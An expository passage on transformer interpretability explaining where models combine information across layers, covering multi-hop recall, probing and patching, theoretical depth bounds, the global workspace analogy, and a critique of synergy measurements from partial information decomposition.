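# Where Transformers Integrate Information Across Their Layers

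## What it means for a transformer to integrate information

A transformer is the kind of neural network behind nearly all current large language models. It turns text into vectors (lists of numbers), passes them through a stack of layers that each change the vectors a little, and outputs a probability for every word or word fragment that could come next. Small models have one or two dozen layers and large ones have eighty or more. Somewhere in the stack, the model has to combine facts that entered it separately. Knowing where this happens could help engineers decide which layers to cut and help researchers find conclusions that a model reaches but never writes down.

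### One question, followed through the stack

Answering the question "How many legs does the animal that spins webs have?" takes two steps, or *hops*. The first goes from the web-spinning animal to the spider, and the second goes from the spider to its eight legs. The spider, which doesn't appear in the question, is the *bridge entity*. Language models continue text, so researchers usually phrase these questions as sentences to complete, such as "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is".

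The model first splits this sentence into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words (we'll assume each word is one token), and looks up a vector for each. That vector, the *embedding*, is the starting value of the *residual stream* at that position. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream as a communication channel that does no processing of its own. At any depth, it is the sum of the embedding and everything earlier layers have added. The vector has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones.

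A layer has two parts, attention and an MLP. Write $h_l$ for the residual stream on entry to layer $l$, and leave out a rescaling step. Then the equations that Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, give for one layer come down to

$$\hat h_l = h_l + \text{Attention}_l(h_l), \qquad h_{l+1} = \hat h_l + \text{MLP}_l(\hat h_l).$$

Both parts add to the stream, and neither replaces it.

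Attention is the only part that moves information between positions. At "webs", an attention head (each layer has several, working in parallel) gives a weight to every token up to and including "webs", extracts a vector from each, and adds the weighted sum to the stream at "webs". Later tokens get no weight, so nothing at "animal" can depend on "spins webs", and "webs" is the first position where the whole description is available. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) is a small network that works on each position separately. It can combine features already in the stream into a new one, such as producing "spider" from "animal", "spins" and "webs".

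The prediction comes from the last position, "is", so attention still has to carry the result there, and some later layer has to combine "spider" with "legs" to get "eight". After the final layer, the model multiplies the vector at "is" by a fixed matrix, the *unembedding*, to get a score for every token in the vocabulary. If these steps worked, "8" has the highest score.

Trained models seem to take roughly this path. In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) built a set of 82,020 two-hop queries, such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", and looked for the layer at which each entity first becomes readable. In LLaMA 2 13B, which has 40 layers, the bridge entity (here John Lennon) appeared on average at layer 7.7, at the last token of its description, and the answer (Yoko Ono) at layer 16.9, at the last token of the prompt. The MLPs contributed more than attention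 to making the predicted word the top-ranked one. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) also reports that evidence for the bridge entity builds up first and the answer's probability rises in later layers.

This order does not always hold. In *Layer-Order Inversion*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested questions with up to four hops. On four-hop questions, the final answer became readable in Llama 3 8B at layer 4.2 on average, before the first bridge entity at layer 5.6. They propose that shallow layers recall many loosely related facts at once and deeper attention layers select among them. They saw no such inversion on two-hop questions, so the order probably holds for the spider example.

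### Reading a layer and interfering with it

One way to test whether "spider" is in there is to use a *probe*, a small classifier trained on a model's activations (the vectors at some layer) to predict a label, such as which animal a prompt describes. If the probe succeeds on new prompts, the information is present at that layer. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, places the heyday of this work between 2016 and 2019, when it produced a rich catalogue of what activations contain.

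Two other methods interfere with the computation. *Ablation* removes a component, or sets its output to zero, to see what changes. *Patching* replaces an activation with the corresponding one from a different input and lets the rest of the forward pass run. If the output shifts toward the other input's answer, the patched activation influenced the output.

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) tested the spider sentence on Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.5. Using a readout that translates activations into words, they found "spider" at intermediate layers, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the output. They then swapped the spider direction in the activations for the ant direction, leaving the rest of each vector unchanged, and the model's top answer changed from 8 to 6.

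Without the swap, the readout would have shown much less, because a model may never use information that a probe can find. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (Huang and Chang, 2025) demonstrates this unusually clearly in a 12-layer vision transformer trained to count objects. A vision transformer processes patches of an image the way a language model processes tokens. In the final layers, a probe on the patches that contain objects recovers the total count with over 90% accuracy, yet patching those activations has no effect on the model's answer. In the middle layers, probes recover the count poorly from the same patches, but copying one object's activation from a two-object image into a one-object image flips the answer from 1 to 2. A probe can therefore pick out layers where the activations don't affect the answer and miss layers where they do. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*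 (2025) recommends using probes only to generate hypotheses, which interventions then have to confirm.

### Three things the word can mean

Researchers use "integrate" to mean different things. Csordás and colleagues apply it to the first half of a network, because later layers may build on what those layers write. Urbina-Rodriguez, Fountas and colleagues (2026), in *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning*, reserve "genuine integration" for cases where the whole is more than the sum of its parts. Neuroscientists use it for a hub that collects results and redistributes them. These different uses alone could explain much of the apparent disagreement about where integration happens.

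*Token mixing* is the movement of information from one token position to another by attention. In the example it happens at least twice, when information from "animal" and "spins" moves to "webs" and when "spider" moves to "is". One measure of mixing is how evenly attention heads spread their weight over the available tokens. Mixing does not necessarily produce an inference. After attention, the stream at "webs" may contain the information needed to infer "spider" without yet representing "spider" itself.

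*Joint computation* means that several components produce together what none of them produces alone. Kim and Lim (2026), in *Functional Depth Is Learned*, make this exact for layers. Let $g_i(h)$ be what layer $i$ adds to the stream when its input is $h$. For an earlier layer $i$ and a later layer $j$, their measure is

$$\delta_{ij}(h) = g_j\big(h + g_i(h)\big) - g_j(h),$$

the difference between what layer $j$ writes with layer $i$'s contribution in its input and what it writes without it. Suppose layer $i$ writes "spider", and layer $j$ writes "eight" only where it finds "spider" in the stream. Take layer $i$ away and layer $j$ writes nothing, so the difference is the whole of "eight". If layer $j$ writes the same vector either way, the difference is zero, however large both contributions are; the two layers merely sit one after the other. For three or more layers, Kim and Lim also subtract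 everything that any smaller group of them accounts for. What remains is the *connected component* of the group.

A second definition of joint computation is statistical. *Synergy* is information that two sources give only together, and *redundancy* is information that either gives alone. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues illustrate synergy with depth perception: neither eye alone encodes three-dimensional structure, but the two together do. They measure synergy between pairs of attention heads, using the size of each head's output while the model generates 100 tokens. Two heads can therefore score as synergistic even if neither feeds into the other, whereas a nonzero $\delta_{ij}$ implies that one does. The two definitions are related, but they may not identify the same layers.

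*Broadcast* makes one representation available to many later components. As Elhage and colleagues point out, information stays in the residual stream until a layer actively deletes it, which makes broadcast easy. But persistence alone is a weak form of availability. If only a leg-counting circuit responds to the representation of "spider", that representation has not been broadcast widely. A stricter test is to change a representation and check whether many different uses of it change to match. In one example, Gurnee and colleagues swapped the representation of France for that of China in prompts about the country's capital, language and continent, and the model answered for China each time.

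These meanings partly overlap. A representation can reach later layers at the same position, or it can reach later positions through attention. In the second case, broadcast is also a form of token mixing.

### Different peaks in one model

To compare models of different sizes, we can use *relative depth*, which is a layer's number divided by the total number of layers, as a percentage. Layer 5 is at 21% in Pythia-410M, a small open model with 24 layers, and at 6% in an 80-layer model. LLaMA 2 13B reaches the bridge entity at about 19% and the answer at about 42%. Gaps of a few points mean little, because counting layers from zero instead of one moves every figure for a 24-layer model by four points, and Gurnee and colleagues sample only 25 evenly spaced layers.

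Suppose a 24-layer model handles the spider sentence in three stages. In layers 1 to 4, attention gathers the description at "webs". In layers 5 to 9, several MLPs, each depending on the one before, compute "spider". In layers 10 to 20, dozens of heads and MLPs read the result from the residual stream. Measuring how widely attention spreads would put integration at around 10% of depth. Measuring how much layers depend on one another would put it at 30%, and counting how many components read each representation would put it at 60%. All three figures are right for this model, and nothing in the architecture requires them to match.

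Measurements on real models are consistent with this kind of spread. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) reports an abrupt switch at layer 5 of Pythia-410M. From that layer on, the first token's vector is enormous, many heads put most of their weight on it, and broad mixing largely stops. Kim and Lim studied the same model and found that connected components of three to six neighbouring layers concentrate, over training, in a band that lies early in the network but not at its very start. Synergy between heads, by contrast, is highest in the middle layers of the models that Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues tested, and the representations that Gurnee and colleagues associate with broadcast lie between roughly 38% and 92% of the way through Claude Sonnet 4.5. The last two results come from other models, so they can't show that Pythia-410M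 has separate peaks for all three.

Even token mixing alone may not happen in a single place. Broad mixing can end early while a few heads still move one particular piece of information much later. Biran and colleagues found that critical information moves to the last token in the middle layers, after the bridge entity has formed. That transfer might barely show up in an average over all heads, even though the answer depends on it.

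### The global workspace, and a network without loops

The work on synergy and the work on readable intermediate concepts both borrow from *global workspace theory*, a theory of the human brain that the psychologist Bernard Baars proposed and the neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene and colleagues developed into a neural model. In this theory, many specialised processors work in parallel and mostly in isolation, and their results compete for a shared workspace of limited capacity. The workspace briefly holds the winning content and broadcasts it to processors across the whole system, including those for memory, language and action. The theory identifies this broadcast with conscious access. *Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (2026) uses the theory to explain why an observer can fail to notice a gorilla in plain view. Information about the gorilla loses the competition and is not broadcast, so the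 observer cannot report it.

The analogy's obvious weak point is recurrence. In the brain, broadcast relies on loops in which later areas feed back to earlier ones. A standard transformer has no such loops within a *forward pass*, the single run through the stack that produces one token, because information goes through each layer only once, from bottom to top. The model does take in its own output on later passes, but only one token at a time. Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace*, see several close similarities between the brain's workspace and what Gurnee and colleagues found, and also discuss the limits of the parallel. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) notes that the workspace and synergy results both point to the middle layers, and that a finding confined to one forward pass does not establish recurrence. Looped transformers are an exception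 to the one-way flow. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) examines one, Ouro-2.6B, that sends its activations through the same 48 layers four times.

Where a transformer integrates information is a question about function. Answering it means identifying which components combine which information and which later components use the result. Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether any of this comes with subjective experience, and the question about layers can be answered without taking one.

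Because information moves through the layers in only one direction, if "spider" emerges only near the top of the stack, the layers that could have linked spiders to eight legs may have already run. This is a *serial* bottleneck, which arises because a pass has a fixed number of steps and each result can be used only in later steps. The literature also uses "bottleneck" for two other limits. A *geometric* bottleneck is a run of layers in which the token vectors together occupy only a few effective dimensions, and it counts as a bottleneck only if later layers lose something they needed. A *capacity* bottleneck is a limit on how many separate concepts a layer can hold at once in a form that later layers can use.

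## How many layers integration needs in theory

Because of the serial bottleneck, every problem needs some minimum number of layers. Theorists have worked out that minimum for a few simple tasks, mostly chains of lookups. They usually assume that an MLP can compute any function of the vector at its own position, so only communication between positions is limited. Real MLPs are weaker, so the impossibility results still apply to them, but the constructions may need extra layers.

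### What one attention layer cannot compute

In a single attention layer, the last position of a prompt can put weight on any earlier token. But the query that sets those weights is computed from the position's state before the layer runs, and each head returns only one weighted sum. A second lookup that depends on the result of the first therefore has to happen in a later layer.

Peng, Narayanan and Papadimitriou (2024) formalize and prove this in *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture*. Their prompt lists $n$ facts about mothers ("the mother of John is Helen") and $n$ about professions ("Helen is a doctor"), followed by a question about the profession of John's mother. To answer it, the layer has to compute $f(g(x))$, where $g$ maps a person to their mother and $f$ maps a person to their profession.

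Now split the prompt among three people. Grace holds the list of mothers, Faye holds the professions and Xavier holds the question. Each head's output is a ratio of two sums over tokens, so Faye can add up the share that comes from her own tokens and send Xavier only that. This takes $d$ numbers for the top of the ratio and one for the bottom, at $p$ bits each, or $H(d+1)p$ bits for $H$ heads. Faye doesn't know that Helen is the person who matters, because nothing passes from Grace to Faye within the layer. Her message has to work for whichever of the $n$ people turns out to be the mother. There are $n^n$ possible lists of professions, and telling them apart takes $n\log_2 n$ bits. So if

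$$H(d+1)p < n\log_2 n,$$

at least two different lists produce the same message, and the layer must get some question wrong. Over random lists and questions, the error rate is at least $R/(3n\log_2 n)$, where $R$ is the shortfall in bits.

A typical 7-billion-parameter model has 32 heads per layer, 128 numbers per head and 16 bits per number. The left side is then 66,048 bits, so the bound guarantees some failures once the list exceeds about 5,300 people. At 10,000 people, the layer must fail at least 17% of the time.

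The theorem is about combining facts that arrive together in the input, so both lists have to be in the prompt. In the spider example, Xavier could apply $f$ without Faye sending anything, because a model learns in training that spiders have eight legs.

A second layer removes the difficulty, since the first can fetch "Helen" and the second can look Helen up. *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (2026) finds a similar gap for depth-first search, which explores a network by following each path to its end before backing up. With $N$ nodes, one layer must route on the order of $N^2$ bits to the output position, but with two layers, about $N\log N$ bits per layer are enough. For a network of 1,000 nodes, ignoring constants, that is a million bits with one layer and ten thousand per layer with two.

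### Longer chains

Does each further step need a further layer? For one kind of chain, yes. Chen, Peng and Wu (2024), in *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer*, study a chain of $L$ functions,

$$i_1 = f_1(w_1), \qquad i_\ell = f_\ell(w_\ell, i_{\ell-1}),$$

where each step needs the previous result and its own piece $w_\ell$ of the query. The prompt lists the functions in reverse order and puts the query last. A causal model, in which tokens can't see later tokens, fails at this task with $L$ layers whenever

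$$Hdp \le n^{2^{-4L}},$$

where $n$ is now the length of the prompt. With $L+1$ layers, a very small model succeeds.

The proof tracks what information has reached the end of the prompt. After each layer, a large set of possible functions further along the chain would still produce identical representations at the later positions. After $L$ layers, this set still contains functions that give different answers.

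The layer with 32 heads has $Hdp = 2^{16}$. At that size, the theorem applies to the one-layer case only when the prompt reaches $2^{256}$ tokens, and to the two-layer case only at $2^{4096}$. It therefore places no practical limit on any real model, but it does show that, in principle, a missing layer can force the width to grow as a power of the prompt length. Only layers with full attention count. *A Provable Expressiveness Hierarchy in Hybrid Linear-Full Attention* (2026) extends the method to models that also use linear attention, a variant that needs less computation, and finds that $L-1$ full layers fail at an $L$-step chain even with $2^{3L^2}$ linear layers after each one.

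A model can also get more steps by writing out its intermediate results. Chen and colleagues show that a one-layer model solves their chain this way. But writing them out takes many forward passes, and this section is about what a model can compute in one.

### Eight hops in three rounds

Many chains don't need a piece of the query at every step, and a much faster method works for these. Suppose a prompt lists eight links, from H → I back to A → B, and asks where A leads after eight hops. Following one link at a time takes eight lookups. The faster method updates all the entries at once. In each round, every entry copies the pointer held by the entry it currently points to, which doubles the length of every pointer.

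| Pointer held by | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | B | C | D | E | F | G | H | I |
| After round 1 | C | D | E | F | G | H | I | – |
| After round 2 | E | F | G | H | I | – | – | – |
| After round 3 | I | – | – | – | – | – | – | – |

Three rounds of joining replace eight single steps. The causal mask doesn't prevent this, because every entry points to something earlier in the prompt. The mask does prevent it in the chain of Chen and colleagues, where an early entry would need a piece of the query that comes after it to join two steps in advance. Without the mask, that chain also takes only about $\log L$ layers.

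Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth*, prove that doubling works in a causal transformer. In their task, one hop finds the most recent earlier occurrence of the current token and moves to the token right after it. In the string "baebcabebdea", the final "a" leads to "b" in one hop and to "c" in two. Their construction does $k$ hops in $\lfloor\log_2 k\rfloor + 2$ layers, with one head per layer. Eight hops take five layers, two to set up the single hops and three to double the number of hops from one to eight.

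They also trained small models, with two to six layers, on up to 16 hops. Models with four layers learned to do 4 hops, those with five layers did 8, and those with six did 16. The attention patterns matched intermediate steps of the construction, so the trained models seem to use much the same method.

Doubling can make intermediate concepts hard to find. In the table, A holds B, C, E and finally I, but never D, F, G or H, so a probe at that position could miss half the chain even though the model computed the answer correctly.

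The same trick works for networks with branches. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2025) describes a transformer that decides whether two nodes are connected by recording which pairs of nodes lie within one step of each other, then within two, four, eight and so on. Two nodes are within eight steps if some midpoint is within four steps of both. For $n$ nodes this takes $18 + 2\lceil\log_2 n\rceil$ layers, so 32 layers can handle 128 nodes and 80 layers can handle 2.1 billion. But the construction also needs $n^3$ blank tokens as working space, which is about two million for 128 nodes and $10^{28}$ for 2.1 billion. Some of its attention heads also have no causal mask.

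In experiments closer to practice, they trained models to track a running product of permutations of five objects, and recorded the longest sequence on which each model stayed at least 95% accurate. Doubling that length took about 4.8 extra layers. At a fixed depth of six layers, doubling the width added only about seven tokens, so extra depth helped far more than extra width. A doubling took only one extra layer in Sanford and colleagues' task, so a layer count from one task can't simply be applied to another.

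### Which limits rest on conjectures

The constructions are proven without relying on conjectures, as are the lower bounds for one layer and for Chen and colleagues' chain. The claim that $k$ hops need *at least* about $\log k$ layers is weaker because Sanford and colleagues derive it from the unproven one-versus-two-cycle conjecture. This conjecture concerns many machines with small memories that exchange messages in rounds. It states that they need a number of rounds proportional to $\log n$ to tell one ring of $n$ nodes from two rings of $n/2$. Such machines can simulate an attention layer in a constant number of rounds, so a transformer of modest width that solved $k$ hops with far fewer layers would refute the conjecture. Proving the conjecture would be a major result. *Simulations between Strongly Sublinear MPC and Node-Capacitated Clique* (2025) points out that a lower bound on rounds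 that grows with $n$ would separate P from NC¹, two standard classes of problems.

Other limits assume that constant-depth circuits are weaker than deeper ones. Merrill and Sabharwal need this assumption to conclude that no fixed-depth transformer solves connectivity for networks of every size. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) needs a similar one to show that a fixed-depth transformer can't find the end of an arbitrarily long chain without writing out steps. Precision also matters, and *Indexing* (2026) lists lower bounds for multi-layer transformers with unlimited precision as an open problem.

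None of the transformer results above depends on the exponential-time hypothesis, which OpenAI proved false in October 2026. The refutation removed the basis for many hardness results, as Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) explains.

### Two predictions for deeper models

All these theorems concern the minimum depth that a computation needs. Models with 24 or 64 layers have many more than the five layers that eight hops require, so the theorems don't determine which layers such models will use.

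Suppose some measurement finds that integration begins at layer 9 of a 24-layer model, a relative depth of 38%. Write $D$ for the number of layers and $\ell$ for the layer of onset. If integration takes a *fixed count* of layers, $\ell$ stays at 9 whatever $D$ is. In a 64-layer model that is a relative depth of only 14%. If the computation *stretches*, the relative depth stays the same, so

$$\ell = \tfrac{9}{24}D,$$

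and the onset in the 64-layer model moves to layer 24.

Integration could plausibly take a fixed number of layers or stretch as models get deeper. Results stay in the residual stream, so finishing early lets more of the later layers use them, which favours a fixed number. But stretching is also plausible, because training optimizes the final prediction rather than how quickly the model reaches it, and a deep model can spread one step over several small updates.

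A mixture is also possible. If the first three layers don't stretch with depth and the rest do, the rule might be $\ell = 3 + D/4$, which gives layer 9 of 24 and layer 19 of 64 (30%). Two models aren't enough to establish such a rule, because a straight line fits any two points. Measurements across families of models are more informative, if they all measure the same thing. The theorems are about moving information between positions and computing with it, and they don't predict where broadcast should begin.

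### A computation with a known number of steps

In *A Theory of Platonic Representations in Language Models*, Doshi, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested what happens to a known computation when a model has more layers than the computation needs. They generated artificial sentences from a tree in which the top symbol expands into two symbols, each of those expands into two more, and so on for four levels, giving a sentence of 16 tokens. Each level has 16 possible symbols, and each symbol has four expansion rules. Two artificial languages share the upper rules but have their own lower rules and vocabulary, so a sentence and its translation have the same abstract structure but different words.

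For this kind of data, *belief propagation* is the best possible way to predict the next token. A belief is a list of probabilities, one for each symbol that a node in the tree might carry. The algorithm first works up the tree, combining beliefs about lower nodes into beliefs about the nodes above them. It then works down the branch that leads to the missing token. With $L$ levels, this takes $L-1$ steps up and $L$ steps down, or $2L-1$ in all, which is seven for the four-level data. Doubling the sentence length adds one level, and so two steps, which means that depth again grows with the logarithm of length.

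In 8-layer transformers trained on these sentences, linear maps from the layers could recover the algorithm's beliefs in roughly the expected order. Translated sentences had the most similar representations in the middle layers, where the theory places the shared abstract symbols.

Doshi and colleagues then varied the number of layers. In models with at least seven, the similarity profile kept its general shape and spread out over the available layers. This is limited evidence for stretching. They describe the match as qualitative, and they compared the similarity of translations, averaged over tokens. They didn't intervene on layers to find where each model first *used* the abstract symbols.

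The profile also depended on the training data, so two models with the same architecture can do their most abstract processing at quite different depths. When the tree always has the same shape, a shortcut can do the whole downward pass in one layer, for five steps in total. Models trained without mixed-language sentences behaved as if they used this shortcut, and their similarity peaked near the end of the stack. When parts of the training sentences were swapped into the other language at a rate of 10%, the peak moved to the middle.

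With synthetic data, researchers can fix the number of steps in advance and change only a model's depth, which is hard to do with large language models. Experiments on small models can also show that ordinary training finds a shallow solution, whereas a construction proves only that one exists. But natural text contains many problems at once, each with its own minimum depth, and a large model can answer some of them from memory. Small models that spread a computation over a handful of extra layers might not spread it over 64 or 80. Having enough layers also doesn't guarantee that a model will use them well. Peng and colleagues collected examples of early-2024 language models that failed at compositions far smaller than those their theorem covers.

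One prediction from the synthetic languages did hold in real language models. Doshi and colleagues reasoned that each layer's vector mixes newly computed abstract content with older surface detail, so subtracting the part that can be linearly predicted from the previous layer should leave mostly the new content. In Mistral-7B and OLMo-3-7B, this subtraction made the vectors for English sentences and their Romanian or Polish translations more similar across most layers. The result supports their account of what the layers contain, but both models have about 7 billion parameters, so it doesn't test the account in much deeper models.

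## Measuring synergy and redundancy layer by layer

The theorems about depth don't establish which layers a trained model uses. One way to find out is to record the activity of the model's attention heads while it generates text, then calculate their synergy, the information they carry only in combination. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues did this in January 2026 for four families of models and found that synergy peaks in the middle layers. How much we can learn about integration from this peak depends on what goes into the calculation.

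### Splitting information into parts

The mutual information $I(Y;X)$ is the number of bits by which knowing $X$ reduces uncertainty about $Y$. Take two fair coin flips, $X_1$ and $X_2$, each recorded as 0 or 1, and let $Y$ be their XOR, which is 1 if the flips differ and 0 if they match. If you see only that the first flip is 1, $Y$ is still equally likely to be 0 or 1, so that flip gives 0 bits about $Y$. The second flip alone also gives 0 bits. Together they determine $Y$ and so give 1 bit, all of which is synergy. *Interpreting Reasoning of Large Language Models via Partial Information Decomposition* (2026) has an example that amounts to encryption, in which one source holds a scrambled bit and the other holds the key, so only the two together reveal the bit.

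If both sources were copies of the same flip and $Y$ were that flip too, each source would give the full bit and the second would add nothing. That is redundancy. *Unique* information is what one source gives and the other lacks. Partial information decomposition (PID) splits the total into these parts:

$$I(Y;X_1,X_2) = \text{Red} + \text{Unq}_1 + \text{Unq}_2 + \text{Syn},$$
$$I(Y;X_1) = \text{Red} + \text{Unq}_1, \qquad I(Y;X_2) = \text{Red} + \text{Unq}_2.$$

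Researchers can measure the left side of each equation, but three equations can't determine four unknowns, so they have to add a rule. The usual rule in this work sets redundancy equal to the smaller of $I(Y;X_1)$ and $I(Y;X_2)$.

Different rules can give different amounts of synergy. Suppose $Y$ is 1 only when both flips are 1. Together, the flips give 0.81 bits of information about $Y$, and each flip alone gives 0.31 bits. The minimum rule counts the 0.31 bits as redundant, which leaves 0.50 bits of synergy. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (Riedl and Rosas, 2026) works through a stricter measure, which counts only what someone could learn about $Y$ without learning anything about either flip alone. This measure gives 0.31 bits of synergy.

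### Following two heads through time

In a running model there is no obvious $Y$. *Integrated information decomposition* (ΦID) gets around this by using the system's own future as the target. For two heads with activity $X^1_t$ and $X^2_t$ at step $t$, it decomposes

$$I(X^1_t, X^2_t;\; X^1_{t+1}, X^2_{t+1}),$$

the information that the present state of the pair gives about its next state. Information can be redundant, unique to the first head, unique to the second or synergistic at step $t$, and any of the same four at step $t+1$, which makes 16 terms, or *atoms*. If information starts out unique to one head and ends up redundant, for example, something has copied it.

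Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues use two of the 16 atoms. *Persistent redundancy* is information that is redundant at both steps. Under the minimum rule, it is the smallest of the four amounts of information that either head at the first step provides about either head at the second. *Persistent synergy* is information that is synergistic at both steps, calculated by subtracting the other 15 atoms from the total.

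### A peak in the middle layers

The study used 60 prompts, ten in each of six categories: grammar correction, parts of speech, arithmetic, common sense, creative thinking and social understanding. The model generated 100 tokens for each prompt. At each token, the researchers recorded one number per head, the length (L2 norm) of its output vector:

$$a_i(t) = \Big\lVert \sum_{s \le t} w_i(t,s)\, v_i(s) \Big\rVert_2 .$$

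Here $w_i(t,s)$ is the weight that head $i$ puts on token $s$, and $v_i(s)$ is the vector it extracts from that token. This gives a series of 100 numbers for each head.

They then ran ΦID on every pair of heads. Gemma 3 4B has 272 heads, which makes 36,856 pairs. For each head, the researchers averaged the results over all the pairs that include it, which gave one synergy value and one redundancy value. They ranked the heads on each value and subtracted the redundancy rank from the synergy rank. A head that ranks 250th from the bottom for synergy and 40th from the bottom for redundancy scores +210. They plotted these scores against relative depth.

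In Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models, the scores were high in the middle layers and low at both ends. The same happened in DeepSeek V2 Lite, where the units were *experts*, which are alternative MLPs within a layer. The model uses only a few of them for each token. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues call the high-scoring units a *synergistic core*. The name and most of the method come from a 2022 brain-imaging study by Luppi and colleagues, *A synergistic core for human brain evolution and cognition*. That study found mostly redundant interactions in sensory and motor areas and synergistic ones in networks that support complex thought.

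The pattern develops during training, so the transformer architecture alone can't explain the peak. Networks with random weights don't have it, and in Pythia-1B, a small open model with public checkpoints, it forms only as training proceeds. Similarly, Kim and Lim found that joint computation by whole layers in Pythia-1.4B stayed near the level that random weights produce until after 2.1 billion tokens, under 1% of the training data.

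### Damaging and training the synergistic heads

A statistical pattern might make no difference to what a model does, so Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues also intervened. They removed heads one after another, either from the most synergistic down or in random order, and measured how far the model's predictions drifted from those of the intact model. At each token they computed the divergence

$$D_{\text{KL}} = \sum_{x} p_{\text{intact}}(x)\,\log\frac{p_{\text{intact}}(x)}{p_{\text{ablated}}(x)},$$

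where $x$ runs over the vocabulary. Both models read the text that the intact model had written, so an early slip couldn't snowball. The measure also works on prompts with no right answer, such as a request for a poem. Behaviour changed disproportionately when the synergistic heads went first.

Drift does not necessarily reduce accuracy, so the researchers ran a second experiment in which they added noise to the top 25% of heads and tested the model on MATH, a benchmark of competition math problems. Noise in the most synergistic heads reduced accuracy disproportionately.

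In the third experiment, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on MATH with reinforcement learning, in which the model tries problems and training strengthens the attempts that succeed. They trained only the synergistic half of the heads, the redundant half or a random half. Each condition had five runs of 5,000 steps, with eight attempts per problem. Training the synergistic half gave significantly higher scores than training either of the other halves. It had no such advantage under supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate written solutions.

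Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues connect this difference to earlier evidence that reinforcement learning generalizes where supervised fine-tuning memorizes. That connection may be right, but the result comes from one small model with five runs per condition. They also scored each run by its best checkpoint out of six, chosen on the benchmark itself, which raises every score, especially where scores fluctuate most.

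These experiments also don't separate the effect of synergy from the effect of depth. The synergistic heads are mostly in the middle layers, so training the synergistic half mostly trains the middle of the network, whereas a random half is spread across all layers. If middle layers matter more for some other reason, the results could look the same. Comparing synergistic heads with other heads from the same layers would distinguish the two explanations. The interventions still show that the ranking identifies heads that matter, which a profile of activity alone couldn't show.

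### What a high score can mean

The norm of a head's output vector measures its length but not its direction. If a head writes "spider" on one prompt and "ant" on another, with equally long vectors, the recorded number is the same, although the two outputs lead to different answers. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that the norm is a simplification, and that their analysis of heads leaves out the MLPs, which may store much of a model's factual knowledge.

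The time steps are tokens, not layers. When a model completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", it can compute "spider" and then "eight" within a single forward pass, but the pass contributes only one number per head. The synergy scores measure how heads' activity changes from one pass to the next. Heads that combine information within a pass plausibly also score highly across passes, but this is an assumption.

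A more awkward problem with the minimum rule is that it can find redundancy between unrelated sources, as Riedl and Rosas warn. The formulas imply an effect on persistent synergy, though neither paper reports it as a finding. Suppose two independent heads are each strong or weak with equal probability, and each stays that way from one token to the next. The total information is 2 bits, one for each head. Nothing in this system combines information, but the 16 atoms have the following values.

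| At step $t$ → at step $t+1$ | Bits |
|---|---|
| Unique to a head → unique to the same head (two atoms) | +1 each |
| Redundant → synergistic | +1 |
| Synergistic → redundant | +1 |
| Unique to a head → synergistic (two atoms) | −1 each |
| Synergistic → unique to a head (two atoms) | −1 each |
| **Synergistic → synergistic** | **+2** |
| The other seven atoms | 0 |

The trouble starts because each head gives 1 bit about the next state of the pair. These are different bits, but the minimum rule treats them as the same one, and the corrections end up in persistent synergy. For any two unrelated heads, the formula gives

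$$\text{persistent synergy} = 2\min\{I(X^1_t;X^1_{t+1}),\; I(X^2_t;X^2_{t+1})\},$$

so it rises with how well each head's activity predicts its own next value. Middle layers could therefore score highly partly because their heads are steady from token to token. Random networks lack the peak, but that doesn't settle the matter, since training could produce steadiness too. One check would be to pair each head with a head recorded during a *different* response, where the two can't interact, and see whether the peak remains. Riedl and Rosas recommend a check of this kind for time series, in which researchers shuffle blocks of the data to break real interactions but keep each series' own rhythm.

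Riedl and Rosas point out that measuring only pairs is another limitation. If $Y$ is 1 whenever an odd number of three coin flips come up 1, any two flips give 0 bits about it and all three give 1 bit. A pairwise analysis would miss this relationship. Going beyond pairs takes much more computation, because a full decomposition has 4 atoms for two sources, 18 for three, 166 for four and 7,579 for five.

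Ranks let us compare where two models peak but not how high. Synergy values of 1, 9 and 2 in three layers give the same ranks as 1.00, 1.02 and 1.01, so a large peak and a tiny one can produce identical curves. Subtracting ranks also makes the scores average to zero in every model, so some heads will look "synergistic" and others "redundant" almost regardless of the data. Only the heads' placement is informative.

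Using the raw values wouldn't fix this. Liardi, Rosas and colleagues (2024), in *Null models for comparing information decomposition across complex systems*, show that raw synergy and redundancy depend heavily on the total amount of information. In their example, two correlated sources contribute equally to a target, and only the amount of noise in the target varies. At the lowest noise level they consider, the sources give 2 bits, of which 56% is synergy; with 100 times that noise variance, they give 0.10 bits, of which 26% is synergy. The system switches from mostly synergistic to mostly redundant, although the relationship between sources and target is unchanged. Dividing by the total doesn't remove the switch, so Liardi and colleagues generate many random systems with the same total information and report where the real one falls among them. Since layers may also differ in noise, a similar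 correction could matter within a single model.

### Later work on reasoning and difficulty

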